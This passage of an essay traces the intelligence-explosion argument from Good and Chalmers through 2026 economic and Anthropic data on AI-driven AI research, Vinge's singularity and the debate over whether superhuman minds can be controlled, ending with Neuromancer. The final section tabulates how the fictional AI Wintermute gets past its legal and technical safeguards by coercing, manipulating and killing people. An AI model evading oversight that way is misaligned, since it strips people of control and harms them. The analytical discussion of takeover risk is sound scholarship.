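The failure shows that the date was wrong, but it doesn't test the claim that such a machine, if built, would set off an explosion. It does count against the idea that machines could easily progress from the intelligence of a lizard to that of a baby and then of Newton. Good had allowed for the possibility that machines would have a ceiling. In that case, he wrote, they would still be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. This is a fair description of the first widely used chatbots, which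 arrived more than forty years after 1978. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, and if one did, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses would break through it.

Good's guess about how the first ultraintelligent machine would be built was better than his guess about when. In the introduction to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He declined to guess about the later machines, which other machines would design.

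### Chalmers's reconstruction

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, restated the argument in 2010 so that critics would have to say which premise they rejected. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

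1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on research and a lack of interest.

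He gave two arguments for the first premise. He argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should manage it faster. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people produce the first AI, because improving some methods would not produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that better sex would not produce genius babies. Similarly, a more exact emulation of a brain would be no more intelligent than the brain itself. A learning algorithm could become more intelligent, because engineers can improve it and train it for longer.

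Chalmers's third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and each machine creates another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original creator. Chalmers takes this as an example of what might count as superintelligence.

This calculation relies on a principle that Good never stated. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's premises establish only that each machine can improve on the last, not by how much. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this endless sequence is better than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. All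 of Good's explicit premises could therefore be true even if the machines became only slightly more intelligent than the first one.

The thesis only has to hold from the first AI+ up to superintelligence, not for every possible mind, and Chalmers thinks this is plausible. He compares Alan Turing, who could design a computer, with an average person, who would design nothing of importance, and considers the difference in their design ability relatively small. The example is weaker than it looks because Turing drew on several centuries of mathematics and depended on other engineers, so the difference in brains does not explain the whole difference in results. It also shows only that a small gain can matter greatly at one point, not that equal gains keep mattering as the problems get harder.

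As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects, even if intelligence stopped rising soon afterwards. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky later examined the question at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

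### A worked example with doubling times

The thesis is easier to judge as a claim about time. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and need 24 months to double their capability. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how long the second and third doublings take.

| Time for each later doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | About 34 hours | Just under 48 months | Infinite at 48 months |
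| 24 months, like the first | 24 months | 240 months | Exponential |
| 20% longer than the one before | About 124 months | About 623 months | Slower than any exponential |

Ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024 in every case, but they take four years in the first, 20 in the second and nearly 52 in the third. In the first case, infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about computing speed. Even if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, instead of 50% less, infinitely many would still fit into 240 months.

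In the third case the machines still improve each other, and their capability still grows beyond any limit if they carry on long enough, but people have decades to study them. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion without preventing superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that machines will ever far surpass people needs a further argument, such as that intelligence has a ceiling.

The first case runs into practical problems well before capability becomes infinite. For the tenth doubling, the machines would have only a day and a half to design, build and test a system twice as capable. That is conceivable if the improvement is purely in software, but not if each new system needs new chips.

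### Do ideas get harder to find?

Economists have measured how past success in research affects later research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same level of capability with half the computing power.

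Whether growth speeds up depends on an elasticity: the percentage by which the rate of further improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient and the number of researchers stays the same. The growth rate rises by itself if this elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The elasticity is the exponent r in the growth law dA/dt = kAʳ. In the table above, it is 2 in the first case, 1 in the second and about 0.74 in the third.

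Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so steady progress requires an ever larger research effort. The constant rate of improvement described by Moore's law held only because companies kept putting more into the technology. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found an elasticity too low for progress to accelerate as long as humans do the research.

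This is a serious objection to the proportionality thesis, but better wheat doesn't breed wheat, and a better AI system can do AI research. Good's argument concerns this second route, and Cunningham and colleagues add it to the model as a "core feedback loop": more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems improve the algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the condition for acceleration becomes

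(effect of efficiency on further improvement) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvement) > 1.

In an invented example, the first term is 0.5 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. A 1% gain in capability must then speed up algorithmic improvement by more than 1%, or the process slows down even though machines are improving machines at every stage. The paper therefore rejects Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and concludes that even machines able to do all AI research would not guarantee one.

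Even a loop that is strong enough today may weaken. If a system writes excellent code but cannot judge which experiments are worth running, its human colleagues will be the bottleneck. If 80% of a project is coding and 20% is deciding what to code, infinitely fast coding makes the project at most five times faster. Experiments also take computing power, and a cleverer researcher cannot run more of them than the available chips allow, so a real system might have to wait for computing time, much as Asimov's computers waited for data. Training data and the chips for training could run short too. But a bottleneck may ease, since a more productive economy can pay for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues model that loop as well.

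Good himself raised one such problem in a note to the 1962 essay, where he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can grow too large. He preferred other explanations for the link between genius and madness, for example that people often mistreat both geniuses and madmen in their youth.

### Which scale for intelligence?

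The proportionality thesis depends on a scale of intelligence on which proportions are meaningful. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each is twice as intelligent as its maker. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% and then 33%, so only the first set of scores satisfies the thesis.

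Chalmers answers that only scales close to the ordinary idea of intelligence count. This doesn't help much, because that idea gives no way to judge whether Newton was twice or ten times as intelligent as his neighbour. His better answer is that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It requires only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons.

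The economic model also suggests that whether algorithms improve at an accelerating rate is a factual question, even if nobody agrees on a scale for intelligence. Engineers can measure algorithmic efficiency in units of computing power, where "twice" has a plain meaning. Capability appears only in the middle of the feedback loop. Stretching the scale used to measure it raises the elasticity leading into capability and lowers the one leading out by the same factor, so their product is unchanged.

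An explosion in machines' ability to design machines might not extend to intelligence in a wider sense. The machines could keep getting better at building machines like themselves and at little else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the code that trains AI systems, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. Chalmers also asks what else would grow along with programming ability, and he finds an explosion of science more plausible than one of happiness.

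### AI doing AI research in 2026

Until recently this debate had almost no data about machines improving machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, gives figures on how far its AI system Claude contributes to the making of the next Claude:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
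- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own product. Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, and that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

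Anthropic runs a test that comes close to what Good described. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But humans set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and a large speed-up of a small program may not carry over to training a frontier model.

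In a project that left more to the machines, agents running on Claude studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

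Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a wrong direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it to propose the next step. A second Claude then decided whether the researcher's step or Claude's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because the researchers had erred in every case, these results are weak evidence of how the models compare with humans in general, and Claude may be an unreliable judge of Claude's work. The improvement between the two models is more informative.

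Anthropic also reports that the length of task AI systems can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, down from seven. An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time, but so would faster growth in companies' spending on chips and researchers. To show that the machines caused the speed-up, someone would have to separate their contribution from that of everything else that grew in the same years.

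METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions, and the difficulty of estimating such effects. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research became fully automatic. The first criticism makes the reported gains less reliable, and the second means that a company could be wrong to feel safe just because humans still do part of the work.

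Cunningham and colleagues roughly compare the feedback with the strength an explosion would require. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On their estimate, each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own) arrived, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times for gains of 15%.

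So AI systems were speeding up AI research in 2026, but probably not by enough to sustain the acceleration without more chips and people. In the worked example, the machines alone would be in the third row of the table. The estimate is uncertain because the 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity. If engineers overrate the help they get, the true figure is lower. But the paper finds ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and it doesn't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

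An intelligence explosion could begin without anyone being sure of it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is too poor to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Most of what outsiders know comes from what AI companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances their AI systems produce.

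## Vinge's claim that the future cannot be predicted past superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument about machines that design better machines, but he thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge answered in 1993 that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. If people cannot direct a greater mind, they may also be unable to foresee what it will do, and Vinge made this limit on prediction central to his version of the Singularity.

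### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, first put the idea in print in "First Word", an opinion column on page 10 of Omni for January 1983. Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the page. The column's comparison with a black hole suits his claim, because the Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down at a black hole's centre. In 1998 Vinge explained that by "singularity" he had meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He thought the word's greatest weakness was probably that it falsely suggests something becomes infinite.

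His novel *Marooned in Realtime* followed in 1986, first as a serial in the magazine Analog, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. Its characters own "bobbles", spherical force fields inside which time stops, so anyone who enters one makes a one-way trip to the future. In Kirkus Reviews' summary of the plot, everyone outside the bobbles vanishes in the 23rd century. Fifty million years later, Yelen Korolev tries to gather the survivors into a society that can last. They have rival theories about the disappearance, such as alien invasion or nuclear war. Vinge discards these until one explanation remains, based on extending the technological trends of the last years before the disappearance.

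*Murder in deep time* (2009), a re-reading of the novel, calls it the book that introduces the idea of the Singularity, though Vinge's Omni column came three years before the novel. Nobody who went through the event appears in the story, so Vinge never has to describe it. Noahpinion, in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, observes that Vinge solves this problem by splitting the world in time. Much like a forecaster, the survivors have the curves up to a certain date and nothing after it. They can't tell from the curves alone whether humanity became something greater or died, since either would leave the Earth empty.

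The novel's date is two centuries later than Vinge's own prediction. The Libertarian Futurist Society (1987) reports in a review that his afterword predicts a change in humanity that people cannot foresee but may live through. Vinge made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

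### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four ways in which the event could come about:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman intelligence.
3. The interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

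Vinge took the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence, but this is a good reason only if the routes are independent. If each of the four had an even chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 94%. But Vinge says that computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware. If these three succeeded or failed together, the probability would drop to 75%. His dates rest mostly on the same hardware trend. He expected the software to be difficult, so he thought machines would become self-aware only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

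Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it would be much easier than AI because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments and designing office networks that would make a group more effective than its members. He thought the internet might lead to the Singularity before anything else did. He estimated that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise have to choose from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

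By this standard, the Anthropic staff who estimated that Claude had quadrupled their output were already amplifying their intelligence. But Claude is itself an attempt to build an intelligent machine, so the routes are hard to keep apart. Vinge expected such overlap and wanted both kinds of research to continue.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but he could not show that it would. One of his reviewers warned that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans have inherited a tendency to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on animal instincts.

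### Faster minds and greater minds

Vinge thought the best analogy for the Singularity was the rise of humans among the animals. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions by letting the failures die. Humans can simulate the outcomes in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations at far higher speeds would make the world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

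This argument is about speed, but Vinge recognised that speed might not be enough. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind greater in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. If not, a fast human mind might also never reach some of the thoughts a greater mind could have.

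The example is less persuasive about people than about dogs. Over the last thousand years, people with much the same brains as their ancestors have discovered calculus and quantum mechanics, which a medieval scholar could not have predicted but could probably have learned. A fast human-like mind could therefore do things that forecasters would fail to predict in practice, but that a patient person could eventually understand. This weak superhumanity is enough for the argument that doubling times will shrink once AI systems take over research, but only strong superhumanity would put events entirely beyond human understanding.

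Vinge describes strong superhumanity, though he admits that it is hard to say what it would be like. Such minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concludes that the new era would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, because these assume separate and lasting minds.

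The same difficulty arises for anyone who hopes to live for ever. After a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would be repeating itself like a tape loop. It would therefore have to grow, and the larger mind might feel little kinship with the person it once was. In a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly, which Kelly's site carries as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), Vinge said that a being a million times greater would resemble Kelly about as much as Kelly resembles the fertilised egg he came from. Vinge thought this was beginning to sound like death, while Kelly thought it sounded like birth. So even someone who took part in the Singularity might not be able to predict what they would want afterwards.

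### Do forecasts fail once greater minds act?

Vinge's argument for the limit on prediction has three steps:

1. People forecast with models of how the world and other people behave.
2. Minds greater than human would make discoveries and choices that these models do not include.
3. Once such minds drive events, people must therefore discard the models.

This shows at most that present models would become unreliable, but Vinge sometimes went further. In the same interview, from which Elon University preserves an extract, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point. That conclusion also requires the premise that no better model is available to humans.

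The economist Robin Hanson organised a debate to examine the claim. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did so, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). Good was among those invited but did not take part. Vinge replied to the comments, and a two-week email discussion followed.

Hanson's own comment attacked Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish. Vinge had used it to show how little people would understand of posthumans, his term for the superhuman beings of the new era. Hanson argued that a goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can think abstractly, and they already have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds. They may be slow to understand a greater mind, but nothing shows that they never could.

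Economics and natural selection may also let us make predictions without knowing what the greater minds are thinking. If many of them compete for limited energy and materials, those that acquire resources and use them to make more minds like themselves will become more common, whatever they believe. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used trends since 10,000 BC to model two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for spending now limits investment, and in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits it. He estimated that the economy might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. He reached this date without describing any superhuman mind, but we can infer little from it about what life would be like afterwards.

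Predictions from selection also hold only under certain conditions. Yudkowsky, another commentator, asked whether superhuman minds would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and even whether there would be more than one of them. A single mind that controlled everything would have no rivals, so nobody could infer its behaviour from competition. Nick Bostrom suggested that people might then look at its values, which its builders would have influenced. He conceded that this works only if the builders make no serious mistake.

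The programmer Hal Finney (1998) used insects to argue that partial prediction is possible. Butterflies have no idea what humans are, but they avoid large animals, and this sometimes saves them from people with nets. Cockroaches know even less about architecture but thrive in houses. Finney inferred that people might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans. This seems right, but relying on such conclusions could be dangerous. A cockroach's instincts don't prepare it for insecticide, and the predictions people can make about posthumans may similarly leave out what they most need to know.

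A spectator who could not predict a single move by Deep Blue could still have predicted that it would beat an amateur at chess. Someone who knows what a capable agent is trying to achieve can often predict the result without knowing the method. Prediction is most limited when nobody knows the goal either.

Bostrom also objected that if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Yet Vinge urges them in his essay to choose good initial conditions, as someone might choose where to start an avalanche. This advice makes sense only if some initial conditions are more likely than others to lead to a good outcome.

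In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still felt intuitively that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had even come to find a more familiar kind of superhuman plausible, one whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but whose unconscious part handled vast amounts of information. It would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

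Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found the milder wording hard to object to. Nine days later, in an email exchange (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Both reactions are fair, because the milder claim is much easier to defend but doesn't show which forecasts will fail or give anyone a reason to stop making them.

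The limit also depends on who is predicting. Michael Lorrey argued in the same exchange that people with amplified intelligence would see further as they advanced, so the Singularity would always lie ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it more as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because it was unclear whether someone who went through it would remain the same person.

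### How quickly would it happen?

Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He wrote that the Post-Human era might begin a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared, or even a day or two. He later called such a rapid change a hard takeoff and a gradual one a soft takeoff. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer.

Hanson questioned the argument that faster processors would bring faster progress. Human progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster, and overall progress did not speed up much in the twentieth century, when computers became enormously faster. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until their total power rivalled that of human brains. Hanson answered that, even then, an economy growing as fast as computing power would double perhaps every two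 years. This would be astonishing by historical standards, but it is only about 6% growth in two months, so Vinge's takeoff would require something more.

Max More, another commentator, accepted that weak superhumanity would follow easily from human-level AI but doubted that strong superhumanity would. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not discovered how to raise it much. A fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. More therefore expected a surge rather than a singularity. His objection is weaker for software than for physical industries.

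### If it can happen, will it?

Vinge did not think people could prevent the Singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that someone else will get it first.

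Vinge's argument depends on the assumption that there will always be a competitor who can build the machine and whom nobody can stop. Whether there will be depends partly on cost and secrecy, because inspectors can find a large factory more easily than a few people with ordinary computers. Anders Sandberg noted in his comment that the United States could not control the development of nuclear weapons worldwide, though the nuclear powers later discouraged their spread. This history supports Vinge's view that monopolies fail, but it also suggests that governments can slow a technology they fear.

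Vinge argues that competitors will want the machine for the advantage it gives them, but also that it will not be anyone's tool. A government that believed both claims would see no advantage in owning one. He could answer that the advantage comes in small steps and that nobody will know which step is the last. In his essay the researchers themselves are surprised, because all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and they were only adjusting some parameters. This answer makes his case much stronger, since rivals could each act sensibly at every step and still end up with something none of them wanted.

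Vinge was more cautious about inevitability in 1998. When Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly certain, Vinge found the idea attractive and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that many successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true. He also described how competition might make the event deadly. Two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win permanently, might take larger and larger risks as the race approached its final hours.

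### Why Vinge rejected Asimov's Laws

If people can't prevent superhuman machines, they might still make them safe. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed restraining them with built-in rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge thought physical confinement was impractical for a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers.

Vinge argued that loose versions of rules such as Asimov's would not protect anyone, while strict ones would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He still called Asimov's idea a wonderful dream, in which a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

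The dilemma assumes that safety always reduces ability and that buyers care more about ability, but neither is true in every case. A bank would not want a brilliant cashier who sometimes stole, and a general would not want a weapon that might choose its own targets. For these buyers, a reliable rule is part of what makes the machine useful. The dilemma is more convincing where the owner gains the advantage and other people bear the risk, as in an arms race. It also assumes that restricted machines must compete with unrestricted ones, which would not happen if every builder had to follow the same rules.

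Vinge's dilemma does not cover the problem in "The Evitable Conflict", where all the Machines follow the same rule, with no unrestricted rivals, and humans still lose control.

Vinge found a little hope in a principle he remembered from Good, though he could not find where Good had published it: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superhuman mind might follow this principle if it expected to meet a greater mind one day. Vinge said most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

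### Signs that no Singularity is coming

Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, improvements in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. They would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

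The Singularity might not happen if brains were far more powerful than most researchers thought. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected that single neurons did so much computing that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every year and a half, the smaller gap takes about 15 years to close and the larger about 50, until about 2042. Even the larger gap would only postpone the Singularity if the trend continued. To prevent it, either the trend would have to stop or machines would have to be unable to think for some other reason, such as those the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had proposed.

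By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely barrier. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a thousandfold increase in power raised effectiveness from 3 to 6, the next thousandfold increase would raise it only to 9. Vinge did not claim this was true, and admitted he had not defined effectiveness. That September he ranked the possible outcomes, putting a very hard takeoff from computing spread over many small devices first and failure to manage complexity second. Intelligence amplification, which he had called the easier route five years earlier, tied for third.

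He suggested watching how programmers worked. If they continued to build large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Engineers train today's neural networks instead of writing out every rule, so on this test the evidence favours Vinge. But the test shows only that programmers found a way round one obstacle, and the new method might still reach a limit of its own. Vinge continued to consider that possibility. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a talk he gave in 2007 called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

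### Why science-fiction writers met the problem first

Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to plausible science, were the first to feel the effects of the Singularity, because their work requires them to describe in detail what technology may do. They used to put godlike beings millions of years in the future. As they followed the trends more carefully, their stories reached the unknowable much sooner, and they felt "an opaque wall" across the future. Even empires of a few planets, and not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to posthumans. In a revised version of the essay, Vinge added that his colleagues had tricks for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. His own included the bobbles and a "Slow Zone", a region of space where technical progress stops after a few hundred years.

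A writer's difficulty is weak evidence about the future, however, because a story needs characters whom readers can understand and a forecast does not. Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 exchange that if human beings dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, a novelist would have nothing to write about, but an economist might notice only a modest rise in output. The easy conversations in "The Last Question" also don't show that the far future will be so familiar.

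The essay's source list has thirty entries, many of them science fiction. They include Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker*, Greg Bear's "Blood Music" and three earlier pieces by Vinge, including his novella "True Names". In "Blood Music", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, biology rather than computing transforms humanity. Vinge quotes at length Ulam's report of von Neumann's remarks and Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine. He mentions Asimov's Laws but cites none of Asimov's works. Asimov's name appears in the list only in the title of a magazine that serialised another writer's novel.

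He lists nothing by Gibson or Kurzweil either. Gibson's absence is more noticeable because Vinge discusses direct links between brains and computers, which he calls an old dream of science fiction. His examples are a 1962 story by Poul Anderson and his own "Bookworm, Run!" of 1966, both published long before *Neuromancer*. Vinge may have read these writers and learned from them, but he did not present his argument as a development of their work.

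## Gibson's Neuromancer and the artificial intelligence that outgrows its legal limits

Vinge called the direct link between brain and computer an old dream of science fiction. In *Neuromancer*, Gibson (1984) gives that link to a thief named Case, who steals data by sending his mind into the matrix, a shared network that its users see as a landscape of light. After Case stole from his criminal employers, they damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer connect. A man called Armitage has him repaired for a new job, with sacs of toxin left in his body that will undo the repair if he doesn't finish in time. Molly, the bodyguard on the job, pays to find out who is behind Armitage and learns that it is an artificial intelligence named Wintermute.

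### Two machines with one owner

Wintermute belongs to Tessier-Ashpool S.A., the company of a reclusive family that includes clones and whose members take turns in frozen sleep. The family owns nearly all of Freeside, a resort in orbit, and nobody has traded a share in the company for over a hundred years. The company has a second AI in Rio de Janeiro, and Case learns only late in the book that it is called Neuromancer.

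Wintermute's mainframe is in Berne, and the AI has limited Swiss citizenship, although the family owns its hardware and basic software. Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind that helps Case, finds this funny. He compares it to owning Case's brain and everything Case knows, while Case's thoughts have Swiss citizenship.

The Flatline also explains that an AI may legally work hard and even buy itself time to write cookbooks, but the authorities will erase any AI that starts to work out how to make itself smarter. The Turing Registry, an international body with its own armed agents, enforces this limit. The Flatline says every AI also has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead as a last resort.

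This rule bans recursive self-improvement. An AI breaks it by making itself smarter, regardless of how much harm it does. Lawmakers would hardly need such a rule unless they expected one improvement to lead to others. So the people of Gibson's world seem to fear something like Good's intelligence explosion, though nobody in the book argues that one would happen.

The ban is hard to enforce because, as the Flatline points out, an outsider can't easily tell a move by the company from a move by its AI. Case runs into this problem when he receives a virus for breaking through an AI's defences and asks who owns the supplier in Frankfurt. The supplier belongs to a firm in Berne, and the chain of ownership leads in a few more steps to Tessier-Ashpool, so on paper the family is paying for an attack on itself.

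### Hiring people to remove the ceiling

Wintermute wants to join with Neuromancer, but its makers made it unable to do so alone. Someone has to speak a code word to a jewelled, head-shaped computer terminal in the family's villa just as Case and the Flatline break through the software that guards the two machines. Wintermute cannot know the word, even if Case learns it and tells Wintermute.

Wintermute therefore recruits people. Armitage was once Colonel Willis Corto, who survived a disastrous raid on Russia and ended up in a French hospital, where doctors were trying to treat schizophrenia by giving patients small computers. Wintermute reached him through his computer and built a new personality on what was left of the old one. It threatens Case with the toxin and also pays him. It speaks to Case in the form of people he knows because, it says, it doesn't have much of what he would call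 a personality.

| Safeguard | How Wintermute gets past it |
|---|---|
| Software defences around the family's computers | Case attacks them with a Chinese military virus that imitates the defences as it works its way in |
| A code word that Wintermute cannot know | Lady 3Jane, a daughter of the family, gives it while Molly holds her by the throat |
| A mechanical lock on the room with the terminal | Wintermute got a child to hide the key in a drawer, then killed the child |
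| Agents of the Turing Registry | A security drone and a robot gardener kill the three agents who arrest Case |

Wintermute needs a human for everything in the table except killing the three agents. The agents charge Case with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence" and want to take him to Geneva to testify at Wintermute's trial. Michele, one of the agents, tells him that he has no care for his species. She says that people dreamed of making pacts with demons for thousands of years and only now can do it, and she asks what his price is. Case never really answers, though the toxin in his body leaves him little freedom to refuse the bargain.

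Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban on superhuman machines. In *Neuromancer*, the machine itself evades its legal limits, without a rival government or company to blame, by finding people who are desperate, greedy or damaged enough to help. Even an agreement among all the world's governments would not have been enough to stop it.

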